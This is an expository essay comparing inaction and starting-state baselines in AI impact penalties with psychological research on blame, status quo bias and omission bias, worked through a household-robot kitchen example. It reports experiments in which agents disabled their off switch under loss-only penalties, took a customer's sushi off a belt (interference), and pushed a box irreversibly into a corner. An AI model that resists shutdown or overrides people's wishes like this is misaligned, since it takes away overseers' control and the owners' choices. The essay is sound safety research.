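# Inaction baselines in AI impact measures and the comparisons people make when they assign blame

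## How a side effect is measured and how blame is measured

An impact measure is a penalty that designers subtract from an AI agent's task reward when the agent changes its environment. It is meant to prevent side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase because it was told only to get to the far side of the room. The change is measured by comparing the outcome with another state, called the baseline. People who blame somebody for a harm also compare what happened with something that could have happened instead. Computer scientists have mostly studied the first kind of comparison, while psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have studied the second. The two comparisons may not agree, so a robot that receives no penalty might still give its owner good reason to complain.

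### Reward, penalty and baseline

Most work on impact measures belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment. An action is what the agent does next, and a policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Reward is a number that the designer assigns to taking an action in a state. Designers usually add an action called the no-op, which stands for doing nothing for one time step. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

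The trouble is that a reward for the task leaves out nearly everything else. Krakovna and colleagues give two examples. If an agent earns reward only for getting from one point to another quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path, the agent will go through the vase. If its task is to make an omelette, it has to break eggs. Both acts are irreversible, but only the broken vase is unwanted, so a flat ban on irreversible change would save the vase and rule out the omelette. The more flexible solution is to keep the reward and subtract a penalty from it:

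r(s,a) − β·d(s;s′)

Here r(s,a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and d(s;s′) measures how far the actual state s is from the baseline state s′. (In the full version, the penalty applies to the state that the action leads to.) The weight β sets how heavily the penalty counts against the reward. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through the vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

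A suitable weight β is hard to find. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a designer who starts with a high β and lowers it step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely.

In the formula, the designer separately chooses a baseline s′ to compare the outcome with and a deviation measure d, which determines how much a given difference counts. Designers have mostly used as the baseline the world as it was at the start, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, or the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a scenario without any action as a frequent choice, and says that this literature uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard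 of good performance. An agent can only compare worlds that it can predict, so Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, list a prediction model as a third component alongside the default world and the measure.

### What counts as a difference

Any action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, so a deviation measure has to pick out the differences that matter. Naiff and Goel discuss one option, in which the agent must keep a long list of features close to its baseline values. The list has billions of entries, from the air pressure in Dhaka to the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. Somebody still has to choose the list, and the wrong list gives absurd results. If it gives most weight to displaced mass, a slight shift in the planets' orbits will count for far more than the death of everyone on Earth.

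Two better-known measures look at what the agent could still do from its current state. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, compares how easily the agent could reach each possible state from the current state and from the baseline, then averages the losses in reachability. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable, so the penalty grows with the damage.

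Attainable utility replaces the list of states with a set of other goals, each a reward function. For each goal, it compares the most reward the agent could collect from the actual state with the most it could collect from the baseline, and it averages the differences. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generated these extra goals at random and found that as few as five sufficed in their small grid worlds. They reason that an action which disturbs many arbitrary goals probably also disturbs the goal the designer had in mind. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility but adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent is running.

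In their standard forms, the two measures also treat gains differently. Relative reachability penalises only losses, while attainable utility penalises every change, including one that leaves the agent better able to reach its goals. Penalising an improvement seems perverse at first.

Turner and colleagues defend penalising gains as well as losses with the case of an agent that expects its operators to shut it down. The agent can achieve nothing once it is off, so hiding from its operators increases its ability relative to shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Krakovna and colleagues ran a test of this kind, in which an agent could disable its off switch. With the never-acted baseline, agents disabled the switch under the loss-only versions of both measures but not under the versions that penalised all change.

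An impact penalty also gives the agent reason to avoid desirable changes. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system in charge of a chemical plant that discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. The penalty would discourage the system from doing so. They use the same plant to show a deeper problem. If the penalty counts the mass of waste, the system will prefer a small quantity of poison to a larger quantity of oxygen. No choice of baseline or penalty weight fixes this, because the measure doesn't account for which changes are bad.

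### Wrongness, blame, responsibility and cause

Psychologists measure blame by giving people a short story and a question, usually with a rating scale. The wording of the question varies a good deal from study to study. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, sorts the wordings into four classes:

- Evaluations say that something is good or bad, and they can apply to anything.
- Norm judgments say what an agent may or must do, typically before the act.
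- Wrongness judgments apply to an intentional act that broke a moral norm.
- Blame judgments apply to a person, come in degrees, and cover accidents as well as intentional acts.

Different classes of moral judgment can give different results even where logic suggests they should agree. In one study that Malle reports, 65% of participants found it permissible to divert a runaway train so that it killed one person instead of several. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of a separate group should have called the diversion wrong, but 49% did.

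The best-known evidence that wrongness and blame differ comes from *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008). The paper begins with two drunk drivers, Hal and Peter, who leave the same bar and skid on the same slick roads. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine. Peter kills a girl and faces two and a half to fifteen years in prison. Their conduct seems equally wrong, yet few people would want to swap or equalise the punishments.

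To see what drives such judgments, Cushman wrote stories that varied three things independently: whether the agent believed the act would cause harm, whether the agent wanted the harm, and whether the harm occurred. In one of them Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding, and either the heat burns the partner's hand or the partner happens to let go in time. Some participants rated how wrong the behaviour was and others rated how much blame the agent deserved. Belief accounted for 62% of the variability in wrongness and 50% in blame, and desire for 21% and 13%. The consequence accounted for only 3% of the variability in wrongness but 22% in blame. (These are shares of the variability in average ratings for each story, so they do not describe how individual people differ from one another.)

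Not everyone finds this split. Malle cites O'Hara and colleagues, who got very similar ratings for "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" and "blameworthy", and Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal, who found no difference in average ratings across several wordings. These results may be weaker evidence against the split than they appear, because Cushman's two groups did not differ reliably in their average ratings either. They differed in how much each factor affected the ratings, which a comparison of averages can miss. Kneer and Machery's study is harder to reconcile with the split. They varied the same kind of moral luck as in the Hal and Peter case and found that it affected ratings of "wrong" and "blameworthy" about equally, and only modestly.

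Researchers also disagree about why outcomes matter. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review the work since Cushman and still conclude that wrongness rests mainly on mental states, while blame and punishment also respond to outcomes. But they report a growing view that outcomes matter partly because people who see a bad result infer that the agent was negligent, that is, could and should have taken more care. Some direct effect of the outcome seems to remain, especially for punishment. If the negligence account is largely right, many people who appear to be reacting to the harm itself are comparing the agent with a more careful one.

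Questions about "responsibility" are the least reliable of those commonly used to measure blame. Malle notes that moral psychologists have almost abandoned the word as a measure because it can mean having caused something, having a duty, being capable of moral decisions, or deserving blame.

Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, use a real election to try to separate the meanings. Bobby McDonald tied for a council seat in Kentucky with 669 votes after telling his wife Katie not to bother voting. He would have won if she had voted for him. The paper measures how far she caused the tie as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would have made her vote decisive. In the tie, N is 0, so her score is 1. If Bobby had lost by two votes, N would be 1 and her score would be one half.

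This score is calculated from the known result. Lagnado and Gerstenberg combine it with how much anyone could have expected, before the count, that the result would depend on Katie. She did nothing, and she counts as a cause only by comparison with a world in which she acted, which will matter a great deal for machines.

People can also judge an AI system's causal role and its blame differently. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about a user who instructs an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, which it then does. On scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI 62.2 for cause and 47.4 for blame, and the user 82 for cause and 86.7 for blame. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution. These estimates did not differ reliably between the AI and the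 user, though with only about 54 people in this condition, that does not prove they were equal. Since the blame ratings still differed by almost 40 points, something other than these estimates must have produced most of that gap.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, distinguishes financial responsibility from moral blame. It cites earlier work in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

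### The main limit of the comparison

An impact penalty and a blame rating serve different purposes. The penalty steers an agent's future behaviour by changing which policy it learns, even if nobody ever looks at the number. When people blame someone, they criticise that person for a past event, though Malle argues that they also use blame to regulate one another's conduct and to prevent the next accident.

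The more serious difference is that blame depends heavily on intention and foresight, which the penalty doesn't measure. Because d(s;s′) compares two states of the world, two agents that bring about the same state receive the same penalty against the same baseline, whatever either of them wanted or expected (though an agent's forecasts do influence which action it chooses). Of the three factors in Cushman's stories, a comparison of physical states could register only the consequence, which explained about a fifth of the variability in blame. People's judgments of intention also depend on the result. In studies by Knobe that Kupfer and colleagues describe, participants judged side effects intentional when they harmed the environment but not when they helped it.

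It would therefore be a mistake to test an impact measure by checking whether its penalties match people's blame ratings. According to Malle, people who judge an unintended harm consider what the agent could have done to prevent it and what the agent should have done. Both require imagining an alternative course of events, so a more modest comparison is between that alternative and the baselines designers use.

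### A robot, a parcel and a running tap

The alternatives are easier to compare in an invented case, where a household robot has to cross a kitchen to fetch a parcel from the back door. When it sets out, the floor is dry and the sink is empty but plugged. At some point a tap is running into the sink, and the robot could turn it off on the way. The case has three versions, which differ in why the water is running.

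| Version | Why the tap is running | Robot only fetches the parcel | Robot also closes the tap early |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The owner forgot it and went out | Sink full, floor flooded | Sink not full, floor dry |
| B | The owner is filling the sink on purpose and will close the tap in time | Sink full, floor dry | Sink not full, floor dry |
| C | The robot knocked it on by accident while crossing | Sink full, floor flooded | Sink not full, floor dry |

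The deviation measure for this kitchen is deliberately crude. It adds one point if the actual kitchen differs from the baseline in whether the sink is full, and another if it differs in whether the floor is flooded, so the score is 0, 1 or 2. The measure penalises changes in either direction, weights the two features equally, and does not depend on what the owner wants.

Suppose the parcel is worth a reward of 10 and β is 2. In version A the robot fetches the parcel and the kitchen floods. The robot's total for this outcome depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a dry kitchen with an empty sink, the deviation is 2 and the total is 10 − 2·2 = 6. If the baseline is a kitchen that has also flooded, the deviation is 0 and the total is 10.

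The owner who comes home to the flooded kitchen may well blame the robot for driving past the tap. The kitchen would also have flooded if the robot had stood still all afternoon, so she is unlikely to be comparing the flood with that. Which alternative do people have in mind when they blame the robot?

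## Comparison with how things stood at the start

The simplest comparison is between the flooded kitchen and the kitchen as the robot found it. Under the starting-state baseline, s′ is always s₀, the state of the world when the agent began, however long it has been running. In the kitchen, s₀ has a dry floor and an empty sink, whatever the tap does later. A designer needs only a record of the starting state to use this baseline, while the inaction baselines require a prediction of what would have happened if the agent had not acted.

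### Why the starting state might deserve protection

The best argument for this baseline is that people have already acted in the environment before the robot starts, so the starting state can reflect what they want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a woman called Alice who sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vases along the way. The robot finds every vase intact. Relatively few of the ways Alice could have moved around the room would have left them all intact, so the robot can infer that she cares about them. Designers easily forget to mention a preference like hers because the room already satisfies it.

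*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates the same idea with a pristine carpet. People must have been walking around it, so the robot should too, even though it never saw anyone do so. The inference works only if different behavior would have left the room looking different. The carpets in Alice's room look the same whether or not she walked on them, so the robot learns little about them.

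This argument supports treating the starting state as evidence of what people want, which is weaker than a case for penalising every departure from it. Lindner and colleagues, in their paper on impact penalties, call a penalty on large changes a coarse approximation to the reward a designer would write if she could list everything that ought to stay the same. Shah and colleagues try to recover that reward directly. They describe a possible reward by a list of weights θ, one for each feature of the world, such as the number of broken vases. They then ask how probable the observed starting state would be if Alice had been pursuing that reward:

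p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

The sum runs over every history τ that could have ended in the starting state s₀. The method assumes that Alice acts almost at random when her options are about equally good and nearly always takes the best one when it is much better than the others. It picks the θ that makes s₀ most probable and adds the resulting reward to the task reward.

Shah and colleagues compared this method with a simple penalty for any change from the starting features, which uses the starting state as its baseline. They ran the comparison in small simulated worlds and first assumed that the robot knew where Alice had begun.

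| World | Penalty on departures from the start | Reward inferred from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase |
| Toy train running on a track | Breaks the train | Leaves the train running |
| Apple trees and a part-filled basket, no task reward | Does nothing | Harvests apples |
| Train that needs a new battery, no reward for supplying one | Does not supply it | Supplies it |
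| Vase far from anywhere Alice would have walked | Avoids the vase | Breaks the vase |

The toy train example shows most clearly how the plain penalty fails. The train's position is a feature that constantly changes, so the agent immediately breaks the train to keep it where it was. The inferred reward puts no weight on the position, because assuming that Alice cares about it would not help explain the starting state.

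The plain penalty does better in the last row. Alice had no reason to go near the distant vase, so the fact that it is intact is no evidence of her wishes, and the inferring robot walks through it. This result depends on the robot knowing where Alice began. If it is unsure, it also considers histories in which she would have come across the vase. Still, a penalty that protects everything also protects things that nobody has yet had a chance to break, and a cautious designer might want that.

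The inference also needs more information than the penalty does. Shah and colleagues gave their robot a correct model of how the world works and a hand-made list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-made features with learned ones and used learned models to simulate human actions backwards in time. In a physics simulator, its algorithm could reproduce a particular skill from a single state that somebody with the skill had produced.

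### The sushi restaurant

The toy train shows the main weakness of the starting-state baseline, which is that the world also changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues built a test for this in a grid world that represents a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's moves, and a hungry customer eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can get there without touching the dish, or it can take the dish off the belt by stepping into the dish's square. Both ways take the same number of steps.

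With a starting-state baseline, an agent can be penalized for changes it did not cause, which gives it a reason to stop them. Stopping a change for this reason is called interference. For example, eating is irreversible, so the agent can be penalized when a customer eats lunch. It then has a reason to take the lunch away, even though nobody wants it to.

Krakovna and colleagues scored the agents from 0 for removing the dish to 1 for leaving it alone, and averaged the scores over 20 training runs. Agents without any penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0, worse than agents with no penalty. The researchers tried eight values of the penalty's weight, β, between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best one for each penalty, so 0 was the best score from any weight they tried.

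The reason is clearest with relative reachability. Once the customer has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish. If the agent takes the dish off the belt, it can still reach some of those states, so the penalty is smaller. Because interfering takes no extra steps in this restaurant, even a small difference in penalty can determine what the agent does. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how much effort an agent would make to interfere.

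A cruder deviation measure, unreachability, did not produce interference. It considers only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state:

d(s;s′) = 1 − R(s;s′)

R is the reachability of the baseline from the current state. It is 1 if the agent is already in the baseline state and 0 if the agent can never reach it. In the restaurant, the agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does, so R is 0 and the penalty is 1 on every route. This constant penalty cannot affect which route the agent chooses, and these agents behaved much like agents with no penalty.

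That is a poor reason to prefer unreachability, which avoids interference in the restaurant only because it doesn't measure how much damage the agent does. In another of the test worlds, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push it into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it somewhere it can still be moved. Neither push allows an exact return to the starting state, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability therefore gives both pushes the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter path and pushes the box into the corner. Unreachability failed this test with every baseline.

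Krakovna and colleagues also tested a belt that carries a vase towards a fall, with a reward for lifting the vase off. Every penalty with the starting-state baseline did well in this test. The vase and sushi belts are physically nearly the same, since each moves an object towards an irreversible end that the agent can prevent, but people want the vase saved and the sushi eaten.

Krakovna and colleagues expected Shah and colleagues' method to interfere too, since it also uses the starting state as its reference. The toy train example is evidence against this, but perhaps only weak evidence. The train had been going round while Alice was in the room, so its position carried no information about her wishes. An uneaten dish, by contrast, could easily look like one that somebody wanted to keep.

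### The same rescue in two kitchens

The kitchen case has the same structure as the two belts. With the starting state as the baseline, and the same reward and β as before, the robot's totals are:

| Version | Only fetches the parcel | Also closes the tap early |
|---|---|---|
| A: the owner forgot the tap | 10 − 2·2 = 6 | 10 − 2·0 = 10 |
| B: the owner is filling the sink | 10 − 2·1 = 8 | 10 − 2·0 = 10 |

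The robot closes the tap in versions A and B. In version A it saves the floor, and the owner will be grateful. In version B she comes back to wash up and finds that the robot has turned off her water. Both are interference, because the robot did not turn on the tap in either case. Version A shows that interference is not always a fault, but the robot's reason for closing the tap is a problem because it has nothing to do with whether anyone wants it closed. In version C the robot did turn on the tap, yet the totals are the same as in version A, since the baseline does not depend on who caused the change.

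Suppose instead that going over to the tap takes 3 points off the total. Closing the tap then gives 7, which is more than the 6 for leaving it open in version A and less than the 8 for leaving it open in version B. The robot now does the right thing in both versions, but only because a flood happens to change two features and a full sink changes one. If the owner were filling a bucket as well as the sink, and the measure counted both, the robot would interfere again.

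Treating the starting state as evidence of what people want would not help much here, because both kitchens look the same when the robot sets out. The plug in the sink might suggest that somebody means to fill it, as a part-filled basket suggests that Alice wants apples, but the plug is there in version A too. The penalty does not compare the features that differ between the two versions, such as whether the owner is still at home.

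Lindner and colleagues reported in 2021 that recent work on impact penalties mainly used the two inaction baselines. People may be more attached to the starting state than the designers of these penalties are, and psychologists have studied that attachment since the 1980s.

### Keeping things as they are, or doing nothing

Someone who sticks with an old pension fund might be showing any of three tendencies:

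- A preference for the status quo is a preference for things staying as they are, even if keeping them that way takes some action.
- A preference for inaction is a preference for not acting, even if things then change.
- The default effect is the tendency to end up with whatever option applies when no choice is made. It can come from either preference, or from never having looked at the form.

In everyday life these tendencies usually favor the same option, because most arrangements continue until somebody changes them. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988), the paper that made the subject famous, defines the status quo option as doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision, which combines the first two tendencies.

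Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students, mostly in their first year of an MBA, a set of imaginary decisions. In one of them, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and chooses between four investments. Some students read that the inheritance was cash. Others read that a significant part of it was already in one of the four investments, and that moving it would cost next to nothing. Across the questions, students tended to choose an option most often when it was the existing arrangement and least often when something else was. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the pattern in a pair of equations:

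share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share in the neutral version

share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83 × its share in the neutral version

If half the students would pick an option from a neutral list of two, about 59% pick it when it is the status quo and about 41% when the other option is. The status quo also affected answers on a continuous scale. Students who played a water commissioner in a drought gave a town 153,000 acre-feet on average if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if he had given it 300,000. A difference of 200,000 in the earlier allocation changed the average answer by only about 50,000.

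The finding has held up fairly well. In a preregistered study, *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with two online samples of just over 300 Americans each. They found the bias in the questions about a safety budget, investments and a choice of college jobs, but little or none in the one about the colour of a new car. They suggest that changing the colour has no drawbacks or risks, while a new job may mean moving house and leaving friends. If so, some of the apparent attachment to the status quo comes from people sensibly guessing at drawbacks that the story left out.

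None of this shows whether people want the old state or want to avoid acting. In the inheritance question, keeping the old investment simply means leaving it alone. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the two by inventing situations in which things change unless somebody objects. In one story, four investors each end up $1,200 worse off than they could have been. Paul thought about selling his shares and did not. George sold his and bought others. Frank's manager asked whether he would object to a switch, and he let it happen. Henry got the same question, objected, and kept what he had. Twenty students ranked how bad the four would feel, with 4 for the person who feels least bad:

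| | Did nothing | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the old shares | Paul, 3.35 | Henry, 1.40 |
| Ended up with new shares | Frank, 2.20 | George, 2.05 |

Frank and Henry make the fairest comparison, because each had to answer his manager. The students thought Henry would feel worse, although he had kept exactly what he started with. If change caused the bad feeling, Frank should feel worse. Across five such stories, 14 of the 20 students usually ranked the person who objected as feeling worse, and four usually ranked them the other way.

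Ritov and Baron found much the same when people chose for themselves. Fifty students made choices about matters such as student loans and medical insurance. Each choice came in several versions, which separately varied which option was the status quo and which required action, signalled by a key press. When changing which option required action changed a student's choice, the switch favoured inaction 72% of the time. When changing which option was the status quo changed the choice, the switch favoured the status quo 51% of the time, as chance would produce.

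However, in versions where both options required action, the switches favoured the status quo 62% of the time, reliably more than half. A preference for the existing state may therefore be real but weak, and easy to miss when people can also do nothing. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, say the earlier study found no such preference when both options required action, which doesn't fit the 62%. They also describe experiments in which Schweitzer found a preference for inaction when no option kept the status quo, and a preference for the status quo when no option allowed inaction.

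Baron and Ritov came closest to testing what people use as a reference point in their own experiments. They asked 63 students to rate, from −100 to 100, how advisable it was to switch or keep a pension fund. They varied the fund's current interest rate separately from the rates the two funds would pay next year. The current rate should make no difference to which fund is better, but students rated an option that kept the rate unchanged about 8 points higher than its future return could explain. In matching questions about unemployment policy, the effect was about 7 points. When the students rated how they would feel about the results, the effect was smaller and not statistically reliable.

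The students' use of zero suggests more directly that the existing state can act as a neutral point. They rated 12.9% of the options that kept the existing rate exactly zero, compared with 2.2% of the alternatives in the same decisions. They gave about as many zeros to acts as to omissions. Other data suggested that the students were measuring from the outcome of doing nothing, though Baron and Ritov call the evidence for this mixed. People probably use both reference points, with the starting state usually the weaker one.

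### Defaults and what they suggest

A default can differ from the status quo. A company that moves every employee to a new pension fund unless they object has made change the default, as Frank's manager did. Outside the laboratory, the default and the status quo are usually the same. Xiao and colleagues describe a study of car insurance in two American states. Pennsylvania drivers had the full right to sue and could give up part of it for a lower price, and 75% kept the full right. New Jersey drivers had a limited right and could pay more for the full one, and only 20% did. In both states, most drivers kept the option that was already in place and required no effort, so we cannot tell from the percentages which of the two mattered.

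Field results of this kind also include people who never made a decision, such as an employee who leaves a letter about her pension unopened and so shows no preference. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that their questionnaire always named an alternative, while in daily life people may not notice that they have a choice. Ritov and Baron's students had to respond in every version, so avoiding the effort of deciding cannot explain their preference for inaction.

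Another, more respectable reason to accept a default is that somebody probably chose it. An employee may reasonably take the standard pension fund as a recommendation from people who know more about pensions than she does. Xiao and colleagues mention a similar argument about the status quo in general, that whoever chose an option earlier presumably checked that it was acceptable, and many others may have done so too.

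This closely resembles the reasoning about Alice's vases. The employee and the robot both treat an existing arrangement as evidence of what somebody wanted, and both are mistaken when nobody wanted it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a German town that had to move to make way for a mine. Planners offered scores of layouts, and the townspeople picked one very like the old town's winding streets, which had developed over centuries without a plan. A tap that its owner has forgotten to turn off is also an arrangement nobody wanted.

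A default suggests what the person who set it thinks the chooser should do, whereas an intact vase suggests what the people living in the house would like for themselves. The vase is therefore a better guide for a robot that is supposed to serve those people.

Ritov and Baron offer some evidence that recommendations are not the whole explanation. They found that students favoured inaction about as strongly when no option was the status quo (67%) as when one was (71%), and inferred that the students were not just reluctant to reverse somebody's suggestion. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a form that supplies option A unless the reader objects can look like advice to take A even if nobody already has A.

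### From choosing to blaming

These experiments measured what people choose, how they think a choice would feel, or how advisable they find it. None measured whom people blame for a harm. Judging advisability comes closest, but in Malle's scheme that means evaluating an option, which does not require that anyone did wrong. A person can prefer to keep her own pension fund without blaming a colleague who switches. The experiments therefore make it plausible that people use the starting state as their comparison when they assign blame, but they are not evidence that people do so.

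The kitchen example gives some reason to doubt that people assign blame by this comparison alone. In version B the sink was empty and is now full, but the owner has no complaint because she wanted it filled. Or suppose the robot spends the afternoon in its charging dock while a pipe bursts under the floor. With the starting-state baseline, it loses 2 points for the flood, just as it would if it had opened the pipe itself. The owner will certainly compare her wet floor with the dry one she left that morning and see that something has gone wrong, but to blame the robot she needs some reason to think that it made a difference.

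Ritov and Baron favour the view that people tend to compare an action with what would have happened if nobody had done anything.

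## Comparison with the agent doing nothing

Many impact measures make much the same comparison. Under the inaction baseline, a flooded kitchen counts as a change only if the kitchen would have stayed dry had the robot done nothing all afternoon. At time t the baseline is

s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾

where sₜ⁽⁰⁾ is the state the world would have reached by time t if the agent had done nothing since time 0. To find it, a designer puts a model of the environment in the starting state s₀ and runs it forward t steps with the agent idle. Unlike the starting-state baseline, this one changes as time passes, so sinks fill up in it and customers eat their lunch. Naiff and Goel treat the result as a random variable where chance plays a part, since the same idle afternoon could turn out in several ways. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of each grid world for this calculation. Nobody has one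 for a real kitchen.

### What "nothing" means

The phrase "done nothing" has at least four meanings. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world with one in which the AI never came on. They imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline is the world the AI would expect if the signal had failed, though they mention in a footnote that the designers would probably try again. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running. Otherwise, people could react to the AI's mere existence, and the two worlds would differ before it had done anything.

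Later work has mostly assumed that the agent is present and takes the no-op at every step. Lindner and colleagues point out that this differs slightly from the agent being absent, because an agent can influence its surroundings just by being there. A robot standing still in a doorway blocks the door. Taking the no-op can also differ from being switched off, since an idle robot arm keeps hold of a glass that it might drop if the power failed. Naiff and Goel suggest that for a language model, doing nothing could mean outputting an empty string.

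A fourth possibility is that the agent hands control to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes Vanessa Kosoy's proposal of this kind, for agents that can delegate any decision. Her baseline is how well things would go if the agent always delegated.

The choice matters even in the kitchen example. Suppose that in version A the owner went out only because the robot would fetch the parcel, and that she can steer the robot from her phone. The robot fetches the parcel and leaves the tap running. As before, the parcel is worth 10 and β is 2.

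| Meaning of "nothing" | What would have happened | Baseline | Robot's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never bought the robot | She waits in for the parcel and closes the tap | Sink not full, floor dry | 10 − 2·2 = 6 |
| The robot is off | Her phone alerts her, and she gets home just as the sink fills | Sink full, floor dry | 10 − 2·1 = 8 |
| The robot stands still | She assumes that all is well | Sink full, floor flooded | 10 − 2·0 = 10 |
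| The robot hands her control | She sees the tap through its camera and closes it | Sink not full, floor dry | 10 − 2·2 = 6 |

The robot's behaviour is identical in every row. Only the imagined behaviour of the owner differs.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives a numerical example in which the same distinction matters. The state is a position on a grid, and positions near a target are worth more to the designer. Human activity tends to move the state towards the target if she deploys no agent, but if she deploys one, the agent's moves determine the position, and it can stay put. The expected value without an agent is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the improvements people then make. An agent that always stayed put would get only the 4.1, so although it did nothing in one ordinary sense, it would leave the designer worse off than if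 she had never deployed it.

From here on, doing nothing means taking the no-op at every step unless another meaning is specified.

### Why interference disappears

In the sushi restaurant, the customer also eats the dish in the imagined world where the agent does nothing. An agent that leaves the dish alone therefore matches the baseline in that respect, while one that takes it off the belt creates a difference. Krakovna and colleagues found that every penalty they tried with the inaction baseline came close to a perfect score in this test, including the two that had scored 0 with the starting-state baseline.

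In the kitchen, the robot's totals are now:

| Version | Only fetches the parcel | Also closes the tap early |
|---|---|---|
| A: the owner forgot the tap | 10 − 2·0 = 10 | 10 − 2·2 = 6 |
| B: the owner is filling the sink | 10 − 2·0 = 10 | 10 − 2·1 = 8 |
| C: the robot knocked the tap on | 10 − 2·2 = 6 | 10 − 2·0 = 10 |

The owner in version B gets her sink of water. The robot also behaves differently in versions A and C, which the starting-state baseline could not tell apart. In version C an idle robot would never have crossed the kitchen and hit the tap, so the flood counts against it and closing the tap brings it back to the baseline. (Agents can also return to a baseline in less welcome ways, which is the problem of offsetting.)

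Version A has got worse, however. The robot now loses 4 points for saving the floor and nothing for letting it flood.

### An idle agent never pays

The result in version A follows from a general property of this baseline. Suppose the agent takes the no-op at every step. The actual history and the imagined one then start in the same state and contain the same actions, so at any time t they are in the same state, sₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾. All the deviation measures described so far give 0 when they compare a state with itself. Unreachability, for example, gives 1 − R(s;s) = 1 − 1 = 0. The penalty is therefore

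β·d(sₜ; sₜ⁽⁰⁾) = β·0 = 0

for any weight β, at any time, and whatever happens to the kitchen.

These penalties are never negative, and doing nothing has a penalty of zero, so an idle agent's reason to act can only come from the task reward. Raising β only makes inaction more attractive.

The derivation assumes that the world is deterministic and that the agent is idle in the same sense as in the baseline. If chance plays a part and the designer compares the real afternoon with a single simulated one, an idle robot may lose points because rain blew in through the window in only one of them. If the baseline is a world in which the owner never bought the robot, a robot that stands still in version A gets a deviation of 2, because the owner would have been at home to close the tap.

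Some designers count it as an advantage that doing nothing carries no penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise inaction baseline partly for this reason. That seems reasonable for an agent that cannot find a safe way to do its task, since it can always do nothing without being penalized. But this is an advantage only if doing nothing is safe.

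Changing the deviation measure helps a little in version A. Suppose the designer switches from the crude kitchen measure to relative reachability, which counts only losses, and ignores how long it takes to reach a state. From the dry kitchen, the robot could still fill the sink or cause a flood by opening the tap again, but it cannot repair a flooded floor, so it could never get from the flooded kitchen back to a dry one. Closing the tap therefore leaves the robot with every option it would have had under the baseline, and the penalty is 0. Krakovna and colleagues got the corresponding result with the vase on the conveyor belt. Lifting the vase off carried no penalty under this measure, but always carried one under measures that counted all changes.

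The robot can now save the floor without penalty, but it still has no reason to. Both options in version A give it 10, so if going over to the tap takes 3 points off the total, as in the earlier example, it will drive past. The loss-only measure also stops protecting the owner's water in version B, where closing the tap carries no penalty for the same reason. The loss-only measures were also the ones that left agents willing to disable their off switch.

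### Cars and other things that cannot just stop

Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should represent safe behaviour. Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but for a car on a highway it probably means a crash. The inaction baseline avoids this problem if the agent starts in a parked car, because an idle agent would have left it parked. If the agent takes over from a human driver at full speed, the baseline soon includes a crash.

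The penalty then depends on the deviation measure. If only losses count, the agent can drive very badly with almost no penalty, because few outcomes are worse than the crash that doing nothing would cause. If all changes count, arriving safely is a large deviation. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that spills coffee in the car while driving along a winding road. Doing nothing at any point would have caused a crash, which would have spilled the coffee anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for the spill. They raise this against the stepwise baseline, which is more exposed to the problem because it starts a new comparison from the moving car at every step.

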